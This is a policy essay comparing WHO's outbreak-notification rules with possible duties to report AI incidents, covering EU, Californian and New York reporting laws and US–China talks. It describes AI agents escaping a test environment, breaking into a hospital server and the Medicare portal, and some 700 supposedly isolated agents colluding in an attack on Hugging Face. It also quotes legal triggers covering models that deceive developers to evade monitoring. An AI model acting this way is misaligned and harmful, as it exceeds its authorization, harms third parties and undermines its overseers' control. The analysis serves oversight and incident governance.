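In July 2020, the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, after President Trump accused the organization of deferring to China. The notice would have taken effect a year later, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered the withdrawal again on 20 January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from other member states and the size of American dues. The American government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

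WHO's Constitution has no procedure for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw with a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. The government gave notice but left dues unpaid, so other members could argue that it had not met its own condition. That argument is unlikely to change much in practice, because WHO can't make a government attend meetings or pay.

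Argentina's government announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. It objected to WHO's advice during the pandemic, especially on lockdowns, and to the political influence of other states. Unlike the United States, Argentina had not reserved a right to withdraw, so its legal position is less clear. When the Soviet Union and several of its allies walked out of WHO around 1950, WHO treated them as inactive members, and they later returned.

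The United States rejected the 2024 amendments separately, in July 2025, while it was still a member. Kennedy and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the amendments gave WHO a larger role in emergencies, used vague terms and had received too little public input. They also complained that governments had done too little about WHO's exposure to political influence and censorship, particularly from China.

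WHO's recommendations are not binding, so the fear that it would order lockdowns is hard to justify. The complaint about political influence has more substance, because WHO must still consult the government concerned before it acts on an unofficial report. By rejecting the amendments, the United States left that weakness in place and exempted itself from the small improvements that governments had managed to agree on.

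The rejection left the United States under the previous version of IHR 2005. Whether that version still binds it after its withdrawal from WHO is debatable. Liechtenstein is bound by the rules without being a WHO member, but it chose this separately, while the United States accepted the rules as a member. If they no longer apply, the United States, which promptly notified WHO of a new influenza virus in 2009, has no duty under them to do so again.

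The Pandemic Agreement will be open to all states, including those outside WHO, so a later American government could still join it. American manufacturers might sign contracts with WHO even if their government stayed out, depending on how negotiators write the annex. Without those manufacturers, WHO's 20 per cent share would come from a smaller supply of vaccines.

### How far blame and rule-making ran together

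The table shows what governments had achieved by mid-November 2026.

| | 2024 amendments | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | Yes, by consensus on 1 June 2024 | Yes, by consensus on 20 May 2025, but without the PABS annex |
| In force | Yes, since 19 September 2025 for most states | No, and not yet open for signature |
| Accepted by the states that matter most | Not by the United States; no reported rejection by China | No state can yet sign or ratify it |
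| Obeyed | Too early to judge | No binding duties to obey |

Governments adopted new rules while still arguing over blame. They were quarrelling over Wuhan in 2024 when the United States, under Biden, joined China in the consensus on the amendments. In 2025 the Assembly adopted the Agreement on the same day that Kennedy attacked WHO and China. But the quarrel did affect the rules, because governments reached agreement partly by leaving out what the accusers most wanted.

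The difference in entry into force has more to do with legal procedure than with blame, since governments had to opt out of the amendments but will have to opt in to the Agreement. Poorer countries' resentment over COVID-19 vaccines is probably contributing to the delay in the annex, because it makes them unwilling to rely on voluntary help. The quarrel over China's early silence is not delaying the annex.

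Blame reduced acceptance of the amendments more than any other factor. The American government used its accusations against WHO and China to justify leaving the organization and rejecting the amendments. It might have done both anyway, because the same administration has left other international bodies that had nothing to do with COVID-19. But the accusations gave it a reason voters could easily understand.

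Fourteen months is a short time in which to judge whether governments will obey the amendments. A prompt report of an outbreak during those months would not show that the amendments had worked, because IHR 2005 already required prompt reporting. A better test would be whether, when a government refuses to cooperate, WHO tells other states what it knows, as it now should under Article 10.

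## What a duty to notify AI incidents would have to settle

No international body has a power like WHO's to warn governments about dangers from artificial intelligence. A few governments require AI companies to report certain incidents, but each collects the reports for its own use.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorization. A near miss is an event that almost causes harm. Many official definitions of an incident are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counts only events that lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also counts near misses.

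### The duties in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" by its results. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

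Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but sets no fixed deadline. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, sets deadlines, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

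The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the Code, counts the deadlines from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 of the Act covers AI systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts it as binding and in force. But the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 may have little practical effect until then.

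California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the very large amount of computation used to train them. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
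3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reporting to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

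| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Binding, but main high-risk duties postponed |
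| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York state authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Few other places have anything similar. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer, and found that ten of the twenty had no reporting duty of their own. Outside the EU, none had a binding rule in force requiring model providers to report serious incidents. Their study leaves out China, which put AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

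None of the EU, California or New York rules requires a government that receives a report to warn a government outside its jurisdiction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California officials may share a report with the US federal government, but the law, SB 53, does not require them to. If they did share one, SB 53 would not require the federal government to tell anyone abroad. Countries do have a duty to warn each other about nuclear accidents, under a 1986 convention.

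### Who knows first, and whom they should tell

A health ministry usually learns of an outbreak from hospitals, many of which it funds or supervises. The company that built an AI model is usually the first to know of an incident involving it, because the company holds the records of what the model did. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026) call this "detection asymmetry" and argue that developers also have the least incentive to report.

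An international duty would therefore need two steps, with the company telling its government and the government telling others. The health rules have a similar weakness, since Guangdong's officials knew about SARS before Beijing gave WHO any figures. For AI, the first step alone can take 15 days in California, whereas WHO had an official account of the Wuhan cluster within four days. An AI system that has broken into computers abroad could do most of its damage in 15 days.

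Companies could instead report directly to an international body. That would remove one delay, but a government might object to a company telling foreigners about a security failure before telling the government's own officials.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a national system for the United States. Companies would have 24 hours to tell a government agency about an incident. The agency could coordinate efforts to contain it, examine the model and require every relevant company to fix the weakness. This would give the American government useful information to share with other countries, but the proposal is about national security and does not require the government to share it.

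### What should trigger a report

Gomez and colleagues designed a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight of them:

1. **Cause:** Did an AI system contribute to the incident?
2. **Scope:** Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate danger:** Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
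4. **Pattern:** Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. **Harm:** What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. **Irreversibility:** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

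The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can share information or offer help, or discards it. The assessor escalates an incident that meets the third criterion even if nobody has confirmed any harm yet.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents:

- **Escalated (five):** a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage, the mass production of sexual images of real people with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian-funded campaign of fake news, and a pro-Russian network's planting of propaganda in AI training data.
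- **Alerts (two):** an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work.
- **Discarded (three):** an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

These results do not give an accuracy rate, because the researchers chose the incidents and had no independent set of correct answers to check against. Haustein and colleagues, by contrast, compared health officials' decisions with those of outside experts. Some of the AI results also depend on debatable judgements. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although people misusing a model is not obviously the same as its developer losing control of it. Neither the sexual images nor the psychological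 harm reached the required severity in any single category, so both escalations depended on adding up many smaller harms.

OpenAI's alleged silence about the future attacker is the closest of the ten cases to concealment. The assessors discarded it because the AI system had not caused the shooting and was only a possible way of detecting the danger. That is reasonable for a rule about AI incidents, but such a rule would leave out some things that an AI company knows and others need to know.

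Gomez and colleagues' main criticism of current laws is that most reporting triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes a critical safety incident only when someone is hurt. The developer may notice the theft at once but be unable to see what the thief does next. By the time anyone can connect an injury to the stolen model, it may be too late to stop others from copying it.

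The health rules require notification sooner, after a single case of smallpox or SARS. Gomez and colleagues argue for treating an AI danger similarly if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm it causes. The theft of a model's weights could meet all three conditions.

A single case of smallpox already seriously harms the patient, and a laboratory can usually confirm it, but no test can establish as reliably that a developer has "lost control" of a model. Companies could disagree in good faith about whether a program that ignored an instruction was out of control or merely faulty. A short list of AI events that companies must always report would work best for events that are easier to check, such as a copy of the model's weights leaving the company's servers.

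The EU's Code is stricter than SB 53 here. It treats the copying of weights by an outsider, or by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company that signed the Code has five days to report it even if nobody was hurt. Schwab and colleagues, however, found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample. Under the Code, the AI Office would learn of a near miss soonest from an update to the company's own safety documents, and the company decides whether the event is important enough to require one.

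Ortega instead proposes that, before releasing a model, companies write a detailed argument that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. This could catch many near misses, but it would also give companies a reason to make their claims vague, because fewer events would weaken a vague claim.

A trigger designed for single events can also miss harm that builds gradually. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting every such conversation would be useless. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal rise instead, but companies would first have to agree on what to count and share enough data to establish what is normal.

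### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a Californian company is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks. On Monday its engineers discover that over the weekend the model got out of its test environment, used a stolen password to enter a hospital group's server in another country, and stored files there. They stop the model. No patient seems to have been harmed, but three hours of records of the model's activity are missing, so nobody can tell whether the files included its weights.

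Annex 2 of the health rules requires a report if the answer to at least two of its four questions is "yes". Applied to this incident, the questions raise several difficulties:

1. **Is the effect serious?** The actual harm looks small, but it could become very large if someone has the weights. The company cannot be sure what happened at the hospitals, and the hospitals cannot tell what the files were.
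2. **Is it unusual or unexpected?** A health office can compare an outbreak with the normal number of cases. The company has only its own tests to go by. If its models had often escaped before, it could call this escape expected, although repeated escapes would be more worrying.
3. **Is there a significant risk of international spread?** The model has already reached another country. But "spread" could also mean that copies are running elsewhere, or that other models have the same weakness. Almost any fault in an online service used worldwide could count.
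4. **Is there a significant risk of restrictions?** Other governments might ban the company's products, and hospitals might stop buying them. This is at least as hard to predict as a travel ban.

The second and third answers are probably "yes", so the incident would require a report. But many trivial faults would also meet those criteria, and a body that received reports of all of them might overlook the serious ones. It is also unclear which government should send the report. Under the health rules, a state reports events on its own territory, but this incident happened in two countries.

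Existing laws would treat the same facts differently. The company would probably not have to report to California, because nobody was hurt. It would have to report if the model had deceived the engineers to escape and its conduct had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's Code would probably give the company five days to report if the company had signed it and it applied to an unreleased model tested in California. No law in the table would require anyone to tell the hospitals' government.

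### Who could check the company's account

Public databases of AI incidents are the nearest equivalents to WHO's unofficial sources, but they rely mostly on media reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That rise could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more press attention.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for these problems in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using methods that health agencies apply to incomplete disease data. They examined 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, which is far too slow for a warning system. They could check the database against collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. No comparable official record exists for most other kinds of AI.

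The victim of a computer break-in may notice it and tell others. The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Companies that sign the EU's Code must themselves watch for incidents in the media and in databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These sources are useful once an incident affects someone outside the company, but they are unlikely to reveal that a model deceived its developer during an internal test.

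Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research examine advanced models before release, but only when companies voluntarily give them access. Schwab and colleagues report that evaluators find this access inconsistent and often have only days to do their work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California's SB 53 requires companies to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The state can therefore learn of a danger before anyone is hurt, but it still relies on the company's own account.

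Independent checking is also harder for AI because the developer often holds the only evidence. In an outbreak, a foreign laboratory can study the virus from an infected traveller, as one in Thailand did in January 2020. An outsider who finds traces of an attack by an unreleased AI model usually cannot examine the model or the records of what its developer asked it to do. An international body would need access to both before it could contradict the developer with confidence.

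### What reporting costs, and whether it admits fault

A company that reports an AI incident may lose customers and face lawsuits, and its competitors may benefit. Other countries could restrict its products, as they restrict trade after an outbreak, and that would also hurt the government that passed on the warning. The penalties for staying silent are small by comparison. SB 53 caps them at $1 million, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

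The EU's Code tries to limit the harm to those who report a serious incident by stating that reporting one "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to Europe's data protection rules, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to penalties, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold for AI. The Code cannot stop customers from leaving, and it does not bind a foreign court or a politician looking for someone to blame.

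International aviation rules take the same idea further by calling for investigations that do not assign blame. Zhang and colleagues recommend similar reviews for AI companies because people close to a failure are more likely to speak honestly if they do not expect punishment. India has planned a national AI incident database in which reporting would carry no threat of a penalty. A law could excuse companies for accidents they report and still punish companies that hide them, much as Reader proposed for outbreaks.

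Confidentiality also reduces the harm that a report can do to whoever files it. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law and told officials to consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on. But if a report stays in a state office, a hospital abroad cannot learn of the danger from it. AI regulators could share reports on a restricted website, as WHO does, if governments trusted one another with the contents.

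### Secrecy and the small number of developers

Governments have particular reason not to share details of AI incidents. An account of how a model broke into a server may help others repeat the attack, and a rival state might exploit the weakness before anyone fixes it. Disclosing a virus's genome can carry a similar risk, but laboratories elsewhere need the genome to make tests. For many AI incidents, governments could share what to look for and how others can protect themselves without describing the full method.

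Military secrecy is harder to work around. Gomez and colleagues had to discard the military targeting case because existing rules often exclude defence uses. If an army and a hospital used versions of the same commercial model, a fault the army found could endanger the hospital, but a rule that excluded defence uses would not require the army to report it.

Some of this is easier because there are few developers. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under its strictest duties, so a regulator could know them all and keep in regular contact. But with so few companies, even an anonymous report might be easy to trace to one of them.

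The bargain between states would also be weaker for AI incidents than for outbreaks. Any country can have an outbreak, so every government that agrees to warn others may one day need a warning itself. The most capable AI models come mostly from the United States and China, so those two governments would owe most of the warnings, and each might fear that the other would use its warnings to gain an advantage.

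## Whether blame and rule-making ran together after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, twice got into other organizations' computers. Agents are AI systems that use software and websites on their own to carry out tasks with many steps. One reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Others broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. As with a disease outbreak, a delay in warning others may have been concealment, or OpenAI may not yet have known what had happened.

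### The Medicare portal

The agent reached the Medicare files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

For the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, so it could not have been concealing it. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for a poor country's health ministry, because a ministry doesn't cause the infections it misses, while OpenAI was running the agent and could decide what records to keep and how soon someone would read them. A company that reviews its agents' activity only after several weeks can often truthfully say that it did not know.

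For the remaining 10 to 40 days, OpenAI knew but had not told the government. Australian officials needed the information to work out which files the agent had reached and whether anyone else could get in the same way. The delay was concealment if OpenAI already had enough evidence for a useful warning, but slow procedure if engineers were still reconstructing events from two-month-old records.

The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI should have reported sooner, but the health rules suggest how much evidence should be enough to require a report. A government must notify WHO of an event that "may" be an international emergency, and can send the details later. By that standard, OpenAI could have sent a short message in August saying that an agent had probably reached files on the portal, and would have needed a good reason to wait for a complete account.

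The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and California sets a 15-day deadline. It is doubtful that either deadline applied to this event, and neither would have required anyone to tell the Australian government. If they had applied, OpenAI would have missed the EU deadline whichever day in August it found out, and California's if it found out before 26 August.

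### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Hugging Face did not conceal the attack. It warned the public within three days of the attack ending, without waiting for anyone to identify the attacker, much as WHO issued its SARS alert in March 2003 before anyone had confirmed the cause.

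OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognize its own part in it. This too looks like ignorance, which is surprising given how much evidence there was. METR, an independent evaluator, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Apparently nobody at OpenAI understood the evidence in time.

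From 20 July, OpenAI had information that Hugging Face, the victim, needed. Whether OpenAI concealed anything after that date depends on how soon it told Hugging Face, not on when it published a full account. OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports 37 days later, but an investigation can reasonably take that long if the people in danger have already been warned.

How quickly the news came out probably depended most on whether the victim noticed the incident. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and had the technical staff to investigate it, so the attack became public without OpenAI's help. The Australian government learned about the Medicare files from the company whose agent had reached them. When an AI incident leaves no visible damage, the developer may be able to decide when anyone else hears of it.

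### Blame and rules from January to December

The table lists the main accusations and inquiries beside the main steps towards rules. Inquiries often lead to blame, though they are not strictly blame themselves, and companies tend to fear both.

| Date in 2026 | Blame and inquiry | Rule-making |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| By April | | New York settles the final text of its RAISE Act |
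| Early September | US Senator Josh Hawley opens a probe of OpenAI over Hugging Face | |
| By 24 September | | American and Chinese officials hold their first dialogue on AI |
| 25 September | | The two governments announce a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September | | President Trump and six companies sign a White House accord |
| 30 September | An official confirms that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies | |
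| 6 October | An Australian parliamentary hearing follows the Medicare incident | |
| 19 November | | Trump and President Xi reach an understanding on military AI |
| 20 November | The US Treasury secretary blames Chinese models for AI attacks | |
| 4 December | China condemns American export controls | China has by now proposed its own export controls on AI tools capable of hacking |

Blame and rule-making went on in the same months, but it is harder to show that either affected the other. The two state laws can't have been responses to the incidents, because legislators wrote both before June. The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, may not have been responding to them either. Axios reported in September that the FTC's investigation covered the whole industry and had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Hawley's probe and the Australian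 hearing are more clearly connected to particular events.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

OpenAI signed the accord while a senator was investigating it, so being blamed did not keep the company away. China similarly joined the consensus on the COVID-19 review in May 2020. Both cases are weak evidence because joining demanded little. An outside auditor might have noticed the Medicare incident before August, but controls, auditors and committees do not in themselves oblige a company to warn a foreign government.

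### The channel between the United States and China

The US-China channel for AI incidents is the closest thing yet to an international duty to warn. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced it at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, along with a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

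Neither incident obviously caused the US–China dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls for regulation from well-known people in technology and politics, and the incidents may have contributed to those calls. But the dialogue came out of trade negotiations. Officials held the first one during the eighth round of US–China economic consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

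In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

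A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The AI channel has a stated purpose but no published terms, whereas IHR 2005 settles much of this for outbreaks through its focal points, its test for unfamiliar events and its deadlines.

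The two states that matter most have both agreed to the channel, whereas they did not both agree to the 2024 health amendments. But its terms have not been published, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it is working or whether either side is using it as promised.

The channel would also have been of little use in the summer's two incidents. In one, an American company's agent reached an Australian government portal, and in the other, OpenAI's agents attacked a private company. Australia is not part of the arrangement, and nothing published about the arrangement requires the United States to pass a warning on to other countries.

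### Whether the November exchange took place

The two governments promised another exchange on AI by the end of November ("by November 2026" in the American text, "in November" in the Chinese). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says both sides confirmed 27 November. It adds that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, and that officials were preparing the second in several meetings, some online.

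It is unclear whether the second round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described it as due that month. On 4 December, Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) covered the two countries' disputes over AI but did not mention a meeting the week before. That article is mostly about computer chips, so the omission is only slight evidence that the meeting did not happen.

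Trump and Xi did talk about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They are unlikely to have meant this as the promised exchange, since Caixin was still expecting one five days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a promise of more cooperation on AI in the Chinese account of the talks, but no major breakthrough.

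The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent described it in a television interview, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Two governments can easily reach such a loose understanding while they are quarrelling, because neither can prove that the other has broken it.

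Trump said that week that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he would accept a bilateral arrangement but reject a worldwide one, in which case he would presumably oppose an AI equivalent of the IHR.

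### Whether outbreaks are a good precedent

The health record might seem to justify some optimism about AI. The argument would go like this:

1. Governments adopted new rules after SARS and COVID-19 although they had been blaming one another.
2. AI incidents resemble outbreaks in the ways that made this possible.
3. So governments can adopt rules after AI incidents too, even while they blame one another.

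The first premise is true, though it rests on only two cases. The quarrel over SARS had cooled before the main negotiations began, and after COVID-19 governments left much of what the accusers wanted out of the new rules. The two cases show that governments can make some rules during a quarrel, but they give much less reason to expect rules about the conduct that caused it.

The second premise carries most of the weight. Outbreaks and AI incidents have plenty in common, such as crossing borders and being easier to contain early. But a resemblance matters here only if it helped governments agree. Three features of the health negotiations probably did:

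- Almost any country could have the next outbreak, so each government wanted warnings from the others.
- WHO already had an assembly, a staff and a set of rules to amend.
- Governments could write a neutral text without first settling who was at fault.

AI incidents have these features only in part.

Many governments want more powerful AI, whereas none wants more outbreaks. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters after Shenzhen, and Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead. A government might therefore stay silent about an incident to avoid revealing what its companies' models can do, or how badly the companies control them. It might also fear that a rule presented as a safety measure was really meant to slow it down.

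This is a serious objection to limits on how companies develop AI. It is weaker against a duty to warn, which leaves a company free to build whatever it likes. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said that keeping humans in charge of military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". A state can compete with another and still want to know that the other's model is running out of control on its own hospitals' computers. A warning could also omit most technical details. This reply is less convincing for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, because a good test of a model's hacking ability shows fairly precisely what the model can do. Abiri wants the dialogue to also cover what developers must do before they release a system, which is where the rivals' interests would conflict most.

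One view is that AI companies will conceal more than governments did during outbreaks, and that a treaty between states will not bind them. People angry about an outbreak tend to blame a government, because a virus has no manufacturer, though the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. When an AI agent breaks into a server, people can blame a specific company, which could lose customers and money. That company has more to lose from admitting an incident than most health officials have from reporting a disease, and it may be the only one that knows about the incident.

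The same fact could make rules easier to agree on, however, because blaming a company can avoid a quarrel between governments. Australia's call for an inquiry in 2020 angered China, but in 2026 Australia's parliament could hold a hearing about OpenAI's agent without accusing the American government. States can also regulate companies under their own law without waiting for a treaty, as California and New York have done.

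This works only while governments treat companies as separate from their home countries. Two allies may manage that easily, but Bessent, in complaining about Chinese models, grouped all of China's developers together and treated their products as a national threat.

Outsiders can't easily prove whose model carried out an attack, or whether anyone ordered it to. Even OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the victim and the developer were in rival states, the developer's government could deny everything and withhold the records.

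A warning can come before attribution. Hugging Face published one before OpenAI had identified the attackers. Governments also amended the health rules without agreeing on where COVID-19 came from. Disputed attribution is a much larger obstacle to compensation and to any rule that punishes a state for staying silent.

Bessent wants each side to use the new channel to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Had China been the victim in July, a channel limited to such warnings would have carried none from the United States before 20 July, because OpenAI did not know until then that its models were responsible. A better arrangement would also let the victim report an attack and ask the other government to check with its companies. WHO's verification requests do much the same for outbreaks.

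In 2003 and 2020, governments could take their disputes to the World Health Assembly, which meets every year even when its members are on bad terms. No similar standing forum exists for AI incidents, and building one from nothing can take decades, as it did with the sanitary conferences of the nineteenth century.

The armed forces of the United States and China meet regularly to discuss encounters between ships and aircraft, and they did so in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officers reviewed how both sides had followed agreed rules of behaviour and chose topics for 2027. A separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These talks show that rivals can keep up a narrow safety arrangement when relations are strained, since the Shanghai meeting took place only days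 after Washington introduced new restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips.

The maritime talks are a better model for the AI channel than WHO, because they involve the same two states and deal with accidents that neither side wants. They also show how limited such a channel would be, since two governments can warn each other privately without informing anyone else, whereas WHO alerts all its members.

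Another weakness of the AI dialogue is that it is part of the trade talks, where Bessent and He Lifeng also have to negotiate over tariffs, minerals and chips. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior officials and regular meetings, but either government could cancel a round on AI safety to show its anger over trade.

Of the four objections, the lack of a forum that includes other countries seems the hardest to answer at present. Governments could create one, but rivals would still have conflicting interests. The argument from outbreaks is enough to refute the claim that blame makes rules on AI incidents impossible. It doesn't show that a binding duty to notify is likely, because the features that helped most with outbreaks are weakest in AI incidents.

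### Blame between rival powers

The Medicare and Hugging Face cases are a mild test of whether governments can make rules while quarrelling, because Hawley's probe and the Australian hearing concerned a company. The American government could support both a domestic accord and a channel with China without having to defend its own conduct.

The accusations of November and December come closer to testing whether blame and rule-making ran together. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from getting around earlier controls by renting computing power abroad. China threatened countermeasures. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders met warmly three days later, with these disputes unresolved. The next day Bessent told his interviewer that "any SI-based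 attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". On 4 December a Chinese spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain".

Taken literally, Bessent's claim was false, since American models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face four months earlier. He may have meant only deliberate attacks. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, which relays a Reuters report, describes the accusation as a claim that people are using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks. Even so, he was condemning Chinese models as a group ten days after proposing that China volunteer warnings about them.

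This could discourage China from using the channel. If it reported that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, it would give the US evidence for Bessent's accusation and perhaps a reason to restrict chips further. But China could also become more willing to report, because a government that already faces restrictions has less to lose by reporting. The formal work on outbreaks allows for both effects, and nobody has yet seen which would be stronger here.

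China's proposed export controls may be an example of blame and rule-making working in the same direction. They would cover Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking, roughly the tools Bessent was complaining about. China may have wanted to answer the complaint, but it may equally have wanted to keep valuable technology at home or to have something to trade for looser chip controls.

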